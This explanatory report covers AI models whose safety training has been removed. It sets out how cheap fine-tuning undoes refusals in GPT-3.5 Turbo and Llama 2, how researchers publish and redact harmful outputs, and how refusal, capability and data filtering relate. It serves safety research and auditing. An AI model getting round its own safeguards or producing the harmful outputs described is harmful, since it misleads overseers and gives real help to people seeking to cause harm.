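# Harmful outputs from AI models whose safety training has been removed: what they show and how to present them

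## What is a model with its safety training removed?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The companies that build the leading models train them to refuse some requests, such as for help with a weapon or for a threatening letter to a named person. A model with its safety training removed no longer refuses these requests. Safety researchers sometimes create such a model on purpose, give it harmful requests, and publish a selection of its answers, usually to show that refusal training hides abilities rather than deleting them. How much the selection proves depends on where a model's abilities and refusals come from, and on how easily the refusals can be removed without changing the abilities.

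### Abilities first, refusals later

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and learns, without hand-written rules, to predict what comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of connections between simple processing units whenever the model makes a mistake. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and they store what the model has learned, including grammar, facts, programming languages and the style of nineteenth-century poets. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has about 117 billion parameters, was pretrained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train.

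Post-training follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. OpenAI used this stage to teach its models to reason through problems, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse some requests. Here, "safety training" means the part of post-training that teaches models to refuse. People do much of the preparatory work. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes large numbers of workers who instruct models when and how to decline.

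Models gain abilities in both pretraining and post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. But training a model to refuse has a different goal from training it to solve harder problems. Refusal training rewards the model for declining a class of requests. It does not remove knowledge of chemistry, for example, from the weights, and removing it without damaging the model would be hard, since pharmacists need much of what a poisoner would want to know.

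Some developers intervene earlier. OpenAI filtered harmful content from its pretraining text, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, so that its models would learn less of it. Removing a model's refusals cannot restore material that was never in its training data. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that such filtering protects open-weight models more robustly, but it describes the protections for these models overall as immature.

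A model's refusal rate, the share of harmful requests it declines to answer, is partly a policy choice by its developers, who can set it high or low. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software on 61 routine biology tasks that a biologist might do in a real study. The share of tasks refused ranged from 7% to 74%. The tasks are not so safe that a good model should always accept them, so neither end of the range is simply a mistake. But refusing 74% of them does not show that a model is bad at biology.

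Trained refusals are one of two layers of protection. The other is a set of filters that the provider runs around the model to screen what users send and what the model returns. Anthropic describes two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in its September 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release). Fable has extra safeguards around it that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. With those outer safeguards off, the model still refused 90.3% of the malicious requests in a coding test. Those refusals came from training, and an unrestricted model lacks them.

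### Where unrestricted models come from

Most of the leading commercial models run on their developers' own servers, and users reach them over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the outer filters are then trivial to switch off. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, can undo them for a tiny fraction of what it cost to put them in.

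In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at the time the free ChatGPT model, for less than $0.20. They had similar success with Meta's open-weight Llama 2. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through an online service, so keeping the weights private is not a complete protection, though the company can still change the service or close an account. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot add protections or revoke access, as OpenAI says of its own open-weight models.

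This matters more because open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

Outside researchers and auditors make unrestricted models because they cannot learn what a refusing model is able to do through ordinary questioning. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send questions and read answers will miss problems, and that permission to fine-tune a model would let them search for dormant harmful abilities.

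The laboratories do similar work on their own models before release, and call the resulting versions "helpful-only". Anthropic tests such versions to see a model's raw capability, and gives outside evaluators versions with and without safety training. Before publishing the gpt-oss weights, OpenAI made internal versions of the larger model to simulate what a skilled, well-funded attacker could turn it into, first for biology and chemistry and separately for hacking. It concluded that even these versions fell short of the level it classes as "High" capability, and it did not release them.

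By far the largest group of unrestricted models is publicly available, mostly on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original unrestricted models posted there between January 2024 and March 2026, by at least 1,055 producers. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, typically into compressed formats that run on an ordinary computer, so taking down the original does not remove the model. NPR counted over 6,000 models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 for July. These news counts are not directly comparable with 10a Labs' total, because they rely on the models' labels and probably include many repackaged copies, while 10a Labs used a language model to sort 17,727 candidates into originals,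 copies and false alarms. NPR and 10a Labs both describe rapid growth.

How people use these models is harder to establish, because use on a personal laptop isn't reported to anyone. 10a Labs examined 1,643 published applications built on these models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The other 75% could serve good or bad purposes. General chatbots were the largest group of applications overall. NPR also heard of legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems, but Stokel-Walker notes that a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for that.

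### Willingness and capability

Suppose a company trains a model to refuse every request for a translation into Welsh. Its refusals don't show how well it can write Welsh. If someone then removes the refusals, the model will attempt a translation when asked, but the quality depends on how much Welsh it learned in training. The result might be good Welsh, clumsy Welsh, or nonsense that looks like Welsh, and a reader who doesn't know the language can't tell which.

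Harmful requests work the same way, and the two quantities can lie very far apart. Stokel-Walker reports Anthropic's tests of a recent open-weight model. With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In a separate set, it managed to produce working attacks on known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts. The tests measured different things, so the second number is not a success rate for the first, but someone who saw only the perfect compliance would badly overestimate what the model could do. (For an attacker who can try again at little cost, 12% may of course be plenty.)

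A comparison in the system card for Mythos 5.1 holds willingness roughly fixed and lets capability vary. Anthropic gave helpful-only versions of four models the job of running a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media, and scored them out of 32. In a scenario about discouraging people from voting, at the hardest setting, the median scores were:

| Helpful-only version of | Median score out of 32 |
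|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 |

The fully trained versions of all four models refused the task, so testing only those versions would not have shown the eleven-point gap between the weakest and strongest models.

Researchers can measure compliance and capability separately from the start. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tests for open-weight models, uses a collection of dangerous requests to test whether a model complies. It tests capability with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are mostly harmless in themselves. The toolkit scores whichever of the four options the model rates most probable, so it gets an answer even from a model inclined to refuse. However, multiple-choice knowledge is only a stand-in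 for the ability to help with a real project.

Capability in this sense does not always lead to harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous abilities, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm. Whether harm occurs also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs, and any filter between its output and the user.

### Two kinds of harmful output

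OpenAI's examples of what its models should not produce, "hateful content or illicit advice", are quite different from each other.

In the first kind of harmful output, the text itself is the harm. Examples are racist abuse, threats, extremist propaganda, disinformation and manipulative messages. A paragraph of abuse is abusive whether or not its statements are true, and a false news story is supposed to be false. An ordinary reader can therefore tell from the output alone that a model can write, for example, convincing hate speech. But a reader cannot tell from the text how it would affect an audience. Anthropic declined to conclude from the high campaign scores that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. One reason was that the targets were simulated users, and a real person might not come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

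In the second kind, the text helps someone cause harm elsewhere. The main cases are instructions for making a weapon and code for breaking into a computer. Such text is useful to an attacker only if it is correct or close enough for the attacker to fix, and fluent prose is a poor guide to whether it is. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on about four thousand short factual questions without web access, the model answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. OpenAI attributes this partly to the model's small size and notes that web access usually reduces such errors. The questions were harmless, but there is no reason to expect the model to recall facts better when a question is harmful.

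OpenAI's biology tests of the same model show that an answer can look good without being useful. In long written answers, the helpful-only versions seemed able to gather relevant information on every stage of creating a biological threat. On a test of finding and fixing mistakes in published laboratory procedures, every model OpenAI tried scored below the median of 42% for scientists with doctorates. That was in August 2025, and models have improved since. By September 2026, Anthropic was taking the precaution of treating its strongest models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical or biological weapons. It based this on much more than how the answers looked, including trials with human participants and testing by experts.

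Some outputs of this second kind are much easier to check than others. A researcher can run code on an isolated computer to see whether it works. Checking a laboratory procedure requires a laboratory, or at least an expert reader, and nobody should check the most dangerous procedures at all.

A single answer can also contain both. A fraudulent email is manipulative in itself and also a tool for theft. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that he worried less about the information in such answers than about some unrestricted models cheerfully encouraging users, for instance by praising a plan to build a bomb. The technical part of that answer is dangerous only if it is accurate, but the praise could push an isolated person further towards violence even if the details were all wrong. A grader therefore has to judge the two parts separately.

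## What have researchers published from such models, and why?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published some harmful text that an earlier version of the model had written. By October, outside researchers were giving the same requests to a model whose safety training they had removed, and using its answers to make almost the opposite point.

### Two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and its attached system card both contain pairs of answers to the same request. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4-early, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but given very little safety training. The other came from GPT-4-launch, the version released to customers. In most of the pairs about harmful requests, GPT-4-early answers, while GPT-4-launch apologises and declines.

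GPT-4-early lacked most of the released version's refusals because OpenAI hadn't yet added them, not because someone had removed them. OpenAI could have gone back a stage further, to the raw pretrained model, but the outside experts testing GPT-4 for dangers found that version hard to use. There were more than 50 of these experts, from fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and disinformation. The early version still refused some requests. It wouldn't say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the released version suggested a local tobacco shop or an airport duty-free counter. OpenAI used these two responses to show that it had cut needless refusals as well as adding useful ones.

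The system card's main table of harmful requests has seven rows, covering mass killing on a tiny budget, making a dangerous chemical at home, laundering money, hiding self-harm, threatening someone with sexual violence, getting an antisemitic message past a website's moderators, and buying an unlicensed gun. An appendix gives the early version's answers at greater length and adds two requests. Other tables cover biased content and propaganda.

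OpenAI replaced the entire answer about the chemical with a short note saying that the model had produced steps and a chemical scheme. It masked the names of some websites and printed most of the remaining text, including the abuse. It noted above one example in the weapons chapter that the information was already online and not specific enough for anyone to make the substance.

When asked for an antisemitic message, the released version also wrote a hostile sentence instead of refusing, and OpenAI pointed to this as a sign of remaining risk. Including this failure makes the table somewhat more credible than if it had shown the released version refusing every request.

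OpenAI called the examples "cherry picked" and said they were there "to provide readers with context about the nature of the observed risks". It added that one example could not show all the ways a problem might appear. A content warning at the front of the system card tells readers to expect sexual, hateful and violent material.

OpenAI did not publish a matching statistic with the pairs. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, its previous model, to respond to requests for forbidden content. That figure compares two different models, so it does not show how often GPT-4-early complied or how much of the improvement came from the last round of safety training. For evidence on those points, readers have to rely mostly on the pairs OpenAI chose.

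### The same requests, put to a modified model

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) is the technical paper behind the finding, described above, that undoing GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards cost less than $0.20. The researchers put 13 requests from OpenAI's tables to the ordinary model and to a copy whose safety training they had removed, and printed the two answers to each request one after the other. The ordinary model gave none of the answers that OpenAI had classed as harmful or biased, while the modified copy attempted all of them.

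OpenAI had used its pairs to show that training could stop a model from giving such answers, and Qi and colleagues used theirs to show the answers coming back. The requests suited this purpose because OpenAI itself had picked them as examples of a problem it had reduced, so nobody could accuse Qi and colleagues of hunting for unusual questions on which the model happened to be weak.

Qi and colleagues said they had redacted the answers "to the same extent" as OpenAI, by matching its examples, but the match is rather loose. They masked the name of a religious group and the nature of a threat, both of which OpenAI had printed, and they blanked out details in an answer about mass killing that OpenAI had printed in full. They were less strict about the dangerous chemical. OpenAI had removed that answer entirely, while they masked the ingredients and kept an outline of the steps.

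Some answers were of little use. One of OpenAI's requests was for a program that calculates how attractive people are from their gender and race. The ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo declined. The modified copy wrote a program but left out the calculation, so it gives everyone a score of zero. The modification made the model comply, but this answer shows no worrying capability.

Qi and colleagues, unlike OpenAI, measured the change that their examples illustrate. They gathered 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's rules prohibit, adapting some from existing collections. They had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The share of answers with the top grade rose from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 80.0% for the smallest chat version of Llama 2. The printed examples make the main result more vivid, but readers can understand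 it without them.

The authors kept the 330 requests and the raw answers private, partly because some answers contained what might have been real links to malicious websites. To let others check the work, they repeated it on AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful instructions that they considered less realistic and therefore less risky to use. They also promised to release their code without the data needed to remove a model's safety training. They told OpenAI about the results before publication. OpenAI might then change its service in ways that would stop others from repeating the experiment exactly, but the authors accepted this because it would make the product safer.

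### The Llama 2 study

The same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported on a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters. The researchers worked with Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI. By their account, Llama 2-Chat 70B was the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Meta had described the model's safety training at length but had not discussed the possibility that somebody would undo it once the weights were public. The researchers set out to show how easily this could happen, and they removed the safety training from three sizes of the model for less than $200 each.

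They then counted refusals on two sets of requests. The modified 70B model refused 5 of the 520 requests in the first set, AdvBench. They were not satisfied with AdvBench because 24 of its instructions are slight variations on a single question about bombs, another 19 mention insider trading, and few cover large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. So they built a second set, RefusalBench, by writing some requests themselves and having GPT-4 produce ten variations on each. It has 783 requests in seven categories: hate, harassment, illegal acts, homicide, misinformation, hacking and weapons.

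The authors revised the paper in May 2024, and the refusal counts on RefusalBench are different in the two versions:

| Refusals out of 783 requests | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2-Chat 70B | 618 | 744 |
| Modified 70B model | 3 (4 after a person read every answer) | 5 |

The refusal rate for the original model rose from 79% to 95%, although the model and the number of requests were the same. In the first version, the authors had detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". A person checked all of the modified model's answers, but the authors describe no such check for the original. The search would have missed refusals worded in other ways, which probably explains the lower first figure. The correction helps the authors' case because it widens the gap between the two models. It is also a reason to be cautious about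 refusal counts in general, because an answer without a stock refusal phrase isn't necessarily harmful.

In every version, the modified model refused fewer than 1% of the requests. It also did about as well as the original on two general tests of ability.

#### What the authors showed

The first version of the paper shows four answers in one figure. One remarks that manipulation is often unethical, then names five tactics for manipulating a partner into staying in a relationship, with a sentence or two on each. Another, written in response to a request for a newspaper article denying the health risks of smoking, is a false news report with a supportive study and a quotation from its lead author. The other two are a list of slurs from the 13-billion-parameter model and a response to a request about deliberately poisoning food.

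The smoking article shows how mixed such outputs can be. It reads like a news story, and a careless reader might well believe the study. But someone running a disinformation campaign would have had to edit it, because the request was for an article saying that smoking has no real health risks, and the model wrote twice that smoking is still dangerous.

Lermen and colleagues replaced most of the letters in the slurs with asterisks and said so in the caption. They did not mark any cuts in the other three answers. They put a content warning at the top of the abstract and another next to the figure, where they also said they did not endorse the responses.

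In the first abstract, after the refusal rates and general test scores, the authors wrote, "we present a selection of harmful outputs produced by our models". They dropped this sentence from the revised abstract, though the paper now prints five outputs, one more than before, with two in the main text and three in an appendix. They may have cut it for length or some other reason, but giving the outputs less prominence is sensible because the refusal counts cover 1,303 requests and the printed answers cover only five.

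#### What the authors held back

Lermen and colleagues considered that their work could lead to harm if somebody obtained the modified model or copied the method to make another. They gave the weights to nobody outside their research group and took ordinary security precautions to guard against the first risk, and they withheld the training data and the exact method to guard against the second. They thought that the general idea, the price and the results would be enough to convince readers, but acknowledged that they might still inspire imitators.

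The researchers judged the risk from their own model to be low, partly because other people had already released unrestricted versions of Llama 2. In their tests, those versions refused slightly more often than their own models did, but still gave harmful answers to the large majority of requests. They made another one because, they say, most of the existing versions had never received Meta's safety training. Those versions showed that people could build an unrestricted assistant from Meta's base model, but not that they could remove Meta's safety training once it was in place.

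The precautions differ from those of Qi and colleagues partly because the models were distributed differently. OpenAI ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own servers, so it could change the service if warned in advance. Meta could not have recalled the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded, so warning the company before publication would have achieved much less, and withholding the method was the main protection left.

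### Why print the answers at all?

All three groups could have described their findings without quoting any harmful sentences. They give several reasons for quoting some, and other reasons are fairly easy to infer.

The most basic reason is to show that the model no longer refuses. When a search for refusal phrases finds none, the answer might still be evasive, off the subject or garbled. Printing a coherent answer rules this out for at least one request. The evidence is stronger with the original model's refusal beside it, as in the pairs from OpenAI and from Qi and colleagues. The figure in the first version of the Llama 2 paper shows only the modified models' answers, so the reader has to trust the refusal count for the original model's behaviour. That takes little trust here because the original refused so often, but printing its refusals too would have added only a line or two per pair.

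Examples also make a rate concrete. A figure such as 5 refusals out of 783 does not tell the reader what the model was willing to write the other 778 times. Under the heading "harassment", for instance, a request might be for a rude joke or for a death threat. This is roughly what OpenAI meant by giving readers context, and Lermen and colleagues similarly said that their examples illustrated "a small part of the potential for misuse". (How far a handful of chosen answers can stand for the rest is a separate problem.)

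Researchers also publish these results to persuade developers, lawmakers and customers. The Llama 2 researchers wanted developers to test what people could turn a model into before deciding to publish its weights, since nobody can reverse that decision. A US legislative proposal at the time would have required developers to test models before deployment to get a licence, and Qi and colleagues pointed out that such tests reveal little about a model that customers can later change. They also warned those customers that ordinary, well-meant customisation had weakened the models' refusals, though less than deliberate attempts did, so a company adapting a model for schoolchildren should not rely on the original developer's safety work.

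OpenAI said it was concentrating on dangers to motivate more work on measuring and reducing them. It presumably had a commercial motive too, because a table in which the finished model behaves much better than the early version can be good advertising for a new product as well as honest research.

The evidence printed in the Llama 2 paper does not match the paper's persuasive aim. Lermen and colleagues wrote that there was "considerable uncertainty" about the risks from the models of 2023. They worried mainly about later models, which might help people to make biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure. A list of manipulative tactics and a half-hearted article about smoking cannot show that later models will have such abilities. The experiment does support the claim that if a future open-weight model is dangerous without its refusals, and its refusals are as easy to remove as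 these were, then the refusals will not protect anyone for long. The printed answers illustrate that claim vividly, but most of the support for it comes from the refusal counts and the low cost of removing the refusals.

The authors also mentioned a use for harmful outputs that doesn't require publishing them. Researchers could have an unrestricted model write large amounts of text on extreme subjects, then use the text to test other models or to study how they represent ideas such as violence.

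### Scores in place of transcripts

More recent work often reports scores where the 2023 papers might have quoted the model. The comparison of political campaigns in Anthropic's September 2026 system card, described above, has the same basic design as OpenAI's comparison of the two GPT-4s. However, Anthropic gave median scores, such as 29.5 out of 32 for the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1, instead of printing answers as OpenAI did.

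One reason for the change is that the tasks have grown. OpenAI's early version of GPT-4 answered a single question, and its answer fitted in a table. A campaign on simulated social media takes many steps, and no one message would represent it well. Scores also make finer comparisons possible. The helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were only half a point apart, and it is hard to imagine a reader detecting that difference from two excerpts. (Whether half a point means anything is another matter.)

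*The Safety Gap Toolkit* goes further: it tests dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so there is no harmful passage to print or redact. OpenAI's 2025 study of what an attacker could turn its gpt-oss models into also relied on test results.

Scores are safer to publish than full answers, and this probably matters more now than it did in 2023. A complete answer from an unrestricted version of today's strongest models could help an attacker far more than anything Llama 2 wrote. But readers have to trust the scoring. Anyone who reads the false article about smoking can notice that it undermines itself, but they can't tell from the number 29.5 alone what a campaign with that score looks like or whether it would fool anybody.

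## Was the ability already in the model?

The 2023 papers pair a refusal from the original model with an answer from the same model after its safety training was removed. For most of these outputs, the original model probably already had the ability to answer. But the pair alone doesn't establish this, because removing the refusals usually involves further training, which could add the ability, and because an answer can look competent when it isn't.

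### Three explanations for one output

The model may already have had the ability before its safety training was removed. An ability that safety training has taught a model not to use is called a residual capability. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 paper quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), argue that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. They argue that it typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and that a little more training in the relevant area brings the hidden ability back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, describes safety training the same way.

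Alternatively, the model may have learned the ability from the fine-tuning that removed its refusals. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on material that included harmful requests with answers, so the modified model could in principle have picked up some of its manipulative tactics there. In the Welsh example, if the fine-tuning material had also contained thousands of Welsh translations, good Welsh afterwards would be little evidence of what the model knew before.

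Or the output may only imitate competence. The false article about smoking credits its main study to a "Dr. John Smith", and the model apparently invented both the study and the researcher. It had learned what a news report about a study looks like and wrote text in that format. That is most of the skill needed to write propaganda, but very little of what is needed to write a laboratory procedure that works.

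A single answer can mix all of these, with an outline the model knew from pretraining, a tone it picked up from the added examples, and details it made up. Researchers can still learn which explanation does most of the work by looking at how the model performs elsewhere:

| Comparison | If refusal hid the ability | If the added training supplied it | If the output imitates competence |
|---|---|---|---|
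| The model before safety training | Does the task about as well | Does it worse or not at all | Writes similar text with similar errors |
| Harmless tasks of equal difficulty | Does well | May do badly | Does badly |
| Harmful topics absent from the added data | Does well | Does badly | Writes fluently but gets things wrong |

The best comparison is with the model before safety training, but few outsiders have that version. Meta published the base version of Llama 2, but a raw pretrained model is hard to question, as OpenAI's outside experts found with GPT-4, so a poor answer might only mean that someone asked badly. Comparing performance on harmless tasks requires someone to judge which tasks are equally difficult. Testing the model on topics absent from the added data requires knowing exactly what that data contained, so researchers who withhold it for safety reasons, as the Llama 2 researchers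 did, have to run the test themselves.

### What the Llama 2 scores can show

Lermen and colleagues ran their modified 70B model on two standard tests. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. After the modification, the MMLU score went from 0.62 to 0.63 and the HellaSwag score from 0.82 to 0.83, differences so small that they are best read as no change.

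These scores show that the modification did not break the model, so there is no reason to suspect that its harmful answers are nonsense from a broken system. The modification also did not make the model more knowledgeable in general. The model already had whatever broad knowledge it drew on when it was still refusing harmful requests.

The exam scores are indirect evidence about harmful abilities, though. All the questions are harmless, and picking one of four options is a different task from writing an article or a plan. If the model learned a narrow skill from the added data, such as making a range of threats, its average score across many subjects would hardly change. The comparison also starts from Llama 2-Chat, which had already been through Meta's safety training. If that training had weakened some ability, equal scores before and after the modification would not reveal the loss.

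In the same paper, the researchers set aside 103 questions about copyright, a subject missing from the added data, and the modified model answered most of them. It refused 1.9% of all 886 questions, which works out to about 12 of the 103 on copyright and 5 of the other 783. The loss of refusals therefore spread beyond the subjects in the added data, though not quite completely. The test shows only that the model was willing to answer, since nobody graded the quality of the copyright answers.

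Perhaps the best argument that the ability did not come from the added training is how little training there was. It cost less than $200 in total. That is enough to change how a model tends to respond, but it is hard to see how it could teach the model much.

### Hiding arithmetic on purpose

A direct test requires tasks with known right answers and a copy of the model from before it learned to refuse. Researchers rarely have either for dangerous requests. Marking an open-ended answer about a weapon, for example, takes an expert and raises other problems. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training or instructing models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions as if they were dangerous. They then undid the refusals in eight different ways and counted how many questions the models got right.

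The tests included 1,000 school word problems, 1,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, and competition mathematics at several levels. Most tests used three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The artificial refusals worked well on the 70-billion-parameter version. An instruction to avoid mathematics made it refuse 99.6% of the school problems, and further training made it refuse 95.5%.

The researchers then kept two quantities apart. One is how often the model gives any answer. The other is how often its answers are correct, counting only the questions it answers, so that leftover refusals do not pass for lost ability. They measured the damage as a share of what the model could do originally:

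$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{base accuracy} - \text{recovered accuracy}}{\text{base accuracy}}$$

The 70B model originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. The most damaging way of undoing the refusals removed 91% of that accuracy, so the model then solved only about 8.5% of them. (The abstract gives the worst loss as 92%, which would leave 7.5%.) Someone who checked only whether the model had stopped refusing would have counted these answers as successes, although more than nine in ten were wrong.

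A loss on the biology questions has to be interpreted differently because each question has four options, so pure guessing would still score about 25%. The 70B model's original accuracy was 79.2%, so even if it had lost all its knowledge, it would lose only about 68% of that accuracy.

Retraining the model largely preserved its accuracy in both subjects. This result matters most for unrestricted models, since many of them are made by retraining. The model had kept its mathematical ability while it was refusing to answer, and retraining recovered nearly all of it. Where accuracy collapsed, the cause was the particular method used to get past the refusals, and how often a method got answers did not reliably predict how good they were.

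One of the researchers' baselines restored answers with no added training and no loss of accuracy in either subject, which is hard to explain unless the ability was there throughout. The retraining result is weaker evidence, because the researchers retrained the models on ordinary questions and correct answers from the forbidden subject, which might have taught some of the ability it appeared to uncover. Teaching a model to refuse one subject also did not seem to harm its performance in others. The smallest Llama scored 83.6% on humanities and social science questions before it learned to refuse mathematics, and 84.6% afterwards.

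Nikolić and colleagues expected that larger models might lose less accuracy, or that accuracy might fall more on harder problems, but they found no clear pattern in either case. On the hardest competition problems, the most damaging method removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy, slightly less than it removed on school arithmetic.

#### Refusals that came from real safety training

An artificial refusal that a model learned quickly may be shallower than one that a developer spent months on. To test refusals from a developer's own safety training, the researchers reworded school math problems to mention crimes or weapons without changing the arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused 92.8% of them because of its existing safety training. The odd wording might itself have confused the model, so the researchers also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions,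 and kept a problem only if the model solved its harmless version. Claude's accuracy fell by up to 26% when its refusals were bypassed.

One of the researchers' examples shows how a wrong answer can look competent. A problem compares the pay of two workers, and the right answer is 20 kilograms of cargo. The model solved the harmless version but refused when the cargo was changed to drugs. After the researchers got past the refusal, it arrived at 7 through a detailed, orderly calculation that a reader would have no reason to doubt without doing the sum.

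A fluent harmful answer may be wrong, and the error may come from the modification rather than from a lack of ability in the original model. This matters for the audits that Casper and colleagues called for, in which outsiders fine-tune a model to search for dormant abilities, because a clumsy modification could make a dangerous model look harmless. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers versions without safety training, so that the researchers could make the same comparison on tasks that are actually harmful but still easy to check, for example in cybersecurity.

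### A gap that grows with the model

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, addresses dangerous knowledge more directly. It multiplies a model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests, and uses the product as a rough estimate of how much dangerous help the model would give. The safety gap is the difference in this estimate between the unrestricted model and the original.

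Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly but complies with only 5% of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.70 × 0.05, or 0.035. If removing the refusals raises compliance to 95% and doesn't change its accuracy, the score becomes 0.665, and the gap between the two scores is 0.63. Nearly all of that gap reflects knowledge the model already had.

FAR.AI measured the gap in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which together ranged from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models got larger, because the larger models had more hazardous knowledge for refusal training to hide. In the chemistry results from FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, larger Llama models answered more of the hazardous questions correctly, with or without their safeguards, and became highly compliant once the safeguards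 were removed.

This comes closer than the Llama 2 scores to a before-and-after test. The toolkit can measure what a model knows while it still refuses, so the researchers did not have to infer the original model's knowledge from the modified version's answers. The fine-tuning also used only 51 examples, on subjects ranging from market manipulation to weapon design, which is too few to contain the answers to nearly 4,000 questions.

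Some of the gap, however, comes from how the score is calculated. A model that complies with every request but guesses the answers will get about a quarter of the questions right and score about 0.25, which is a large part of the total for the smallest models. FAR.AI also calls the product a limited estimator. A better test would need dangerous questions with expert answers, but FAR.AI knew of no such collection and thought that publishing one could be a serious security risk.

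### Never teaching it in the first place

Several recent studies test how well a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining text, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. They also help check the argument so far, because they show how a model that lacks the ability behaves when fine-tuned.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents about biology with possible military or terrorist uses. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about this biology but showed no loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtering remained effective after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier protections had typically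 failed within several hundred.

Together with FAR.AI's 51 examples, this result strongly supports residual capability as the usual explanation. If a small amount of fine-tuning supplied the knowledge, it should have worked on the filtered models too. So an ability that appears after a few dozen examples was almost certainly already in the model, while one that takes hundreds of millions of tokens to appear may well be new.

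In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents. Models can learn even from short fragments of text. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

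The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and about normally in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent reduction in computation was only about 30-fold. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the gap that FAR.AI measured widens as models grow. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer can use both protections.

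Developers may be able to do more than filter the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining and, at intervals during it, also trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

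These are small models by current standards, and most of the tests concern medicine or harmless proxies for dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. A harmful output from a model with web access may therefore contain knowledge that was in neither the original weights nor the added training, so authors who publish such an output should state whether the model could search the web.

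### Kimi K3.1 Pro

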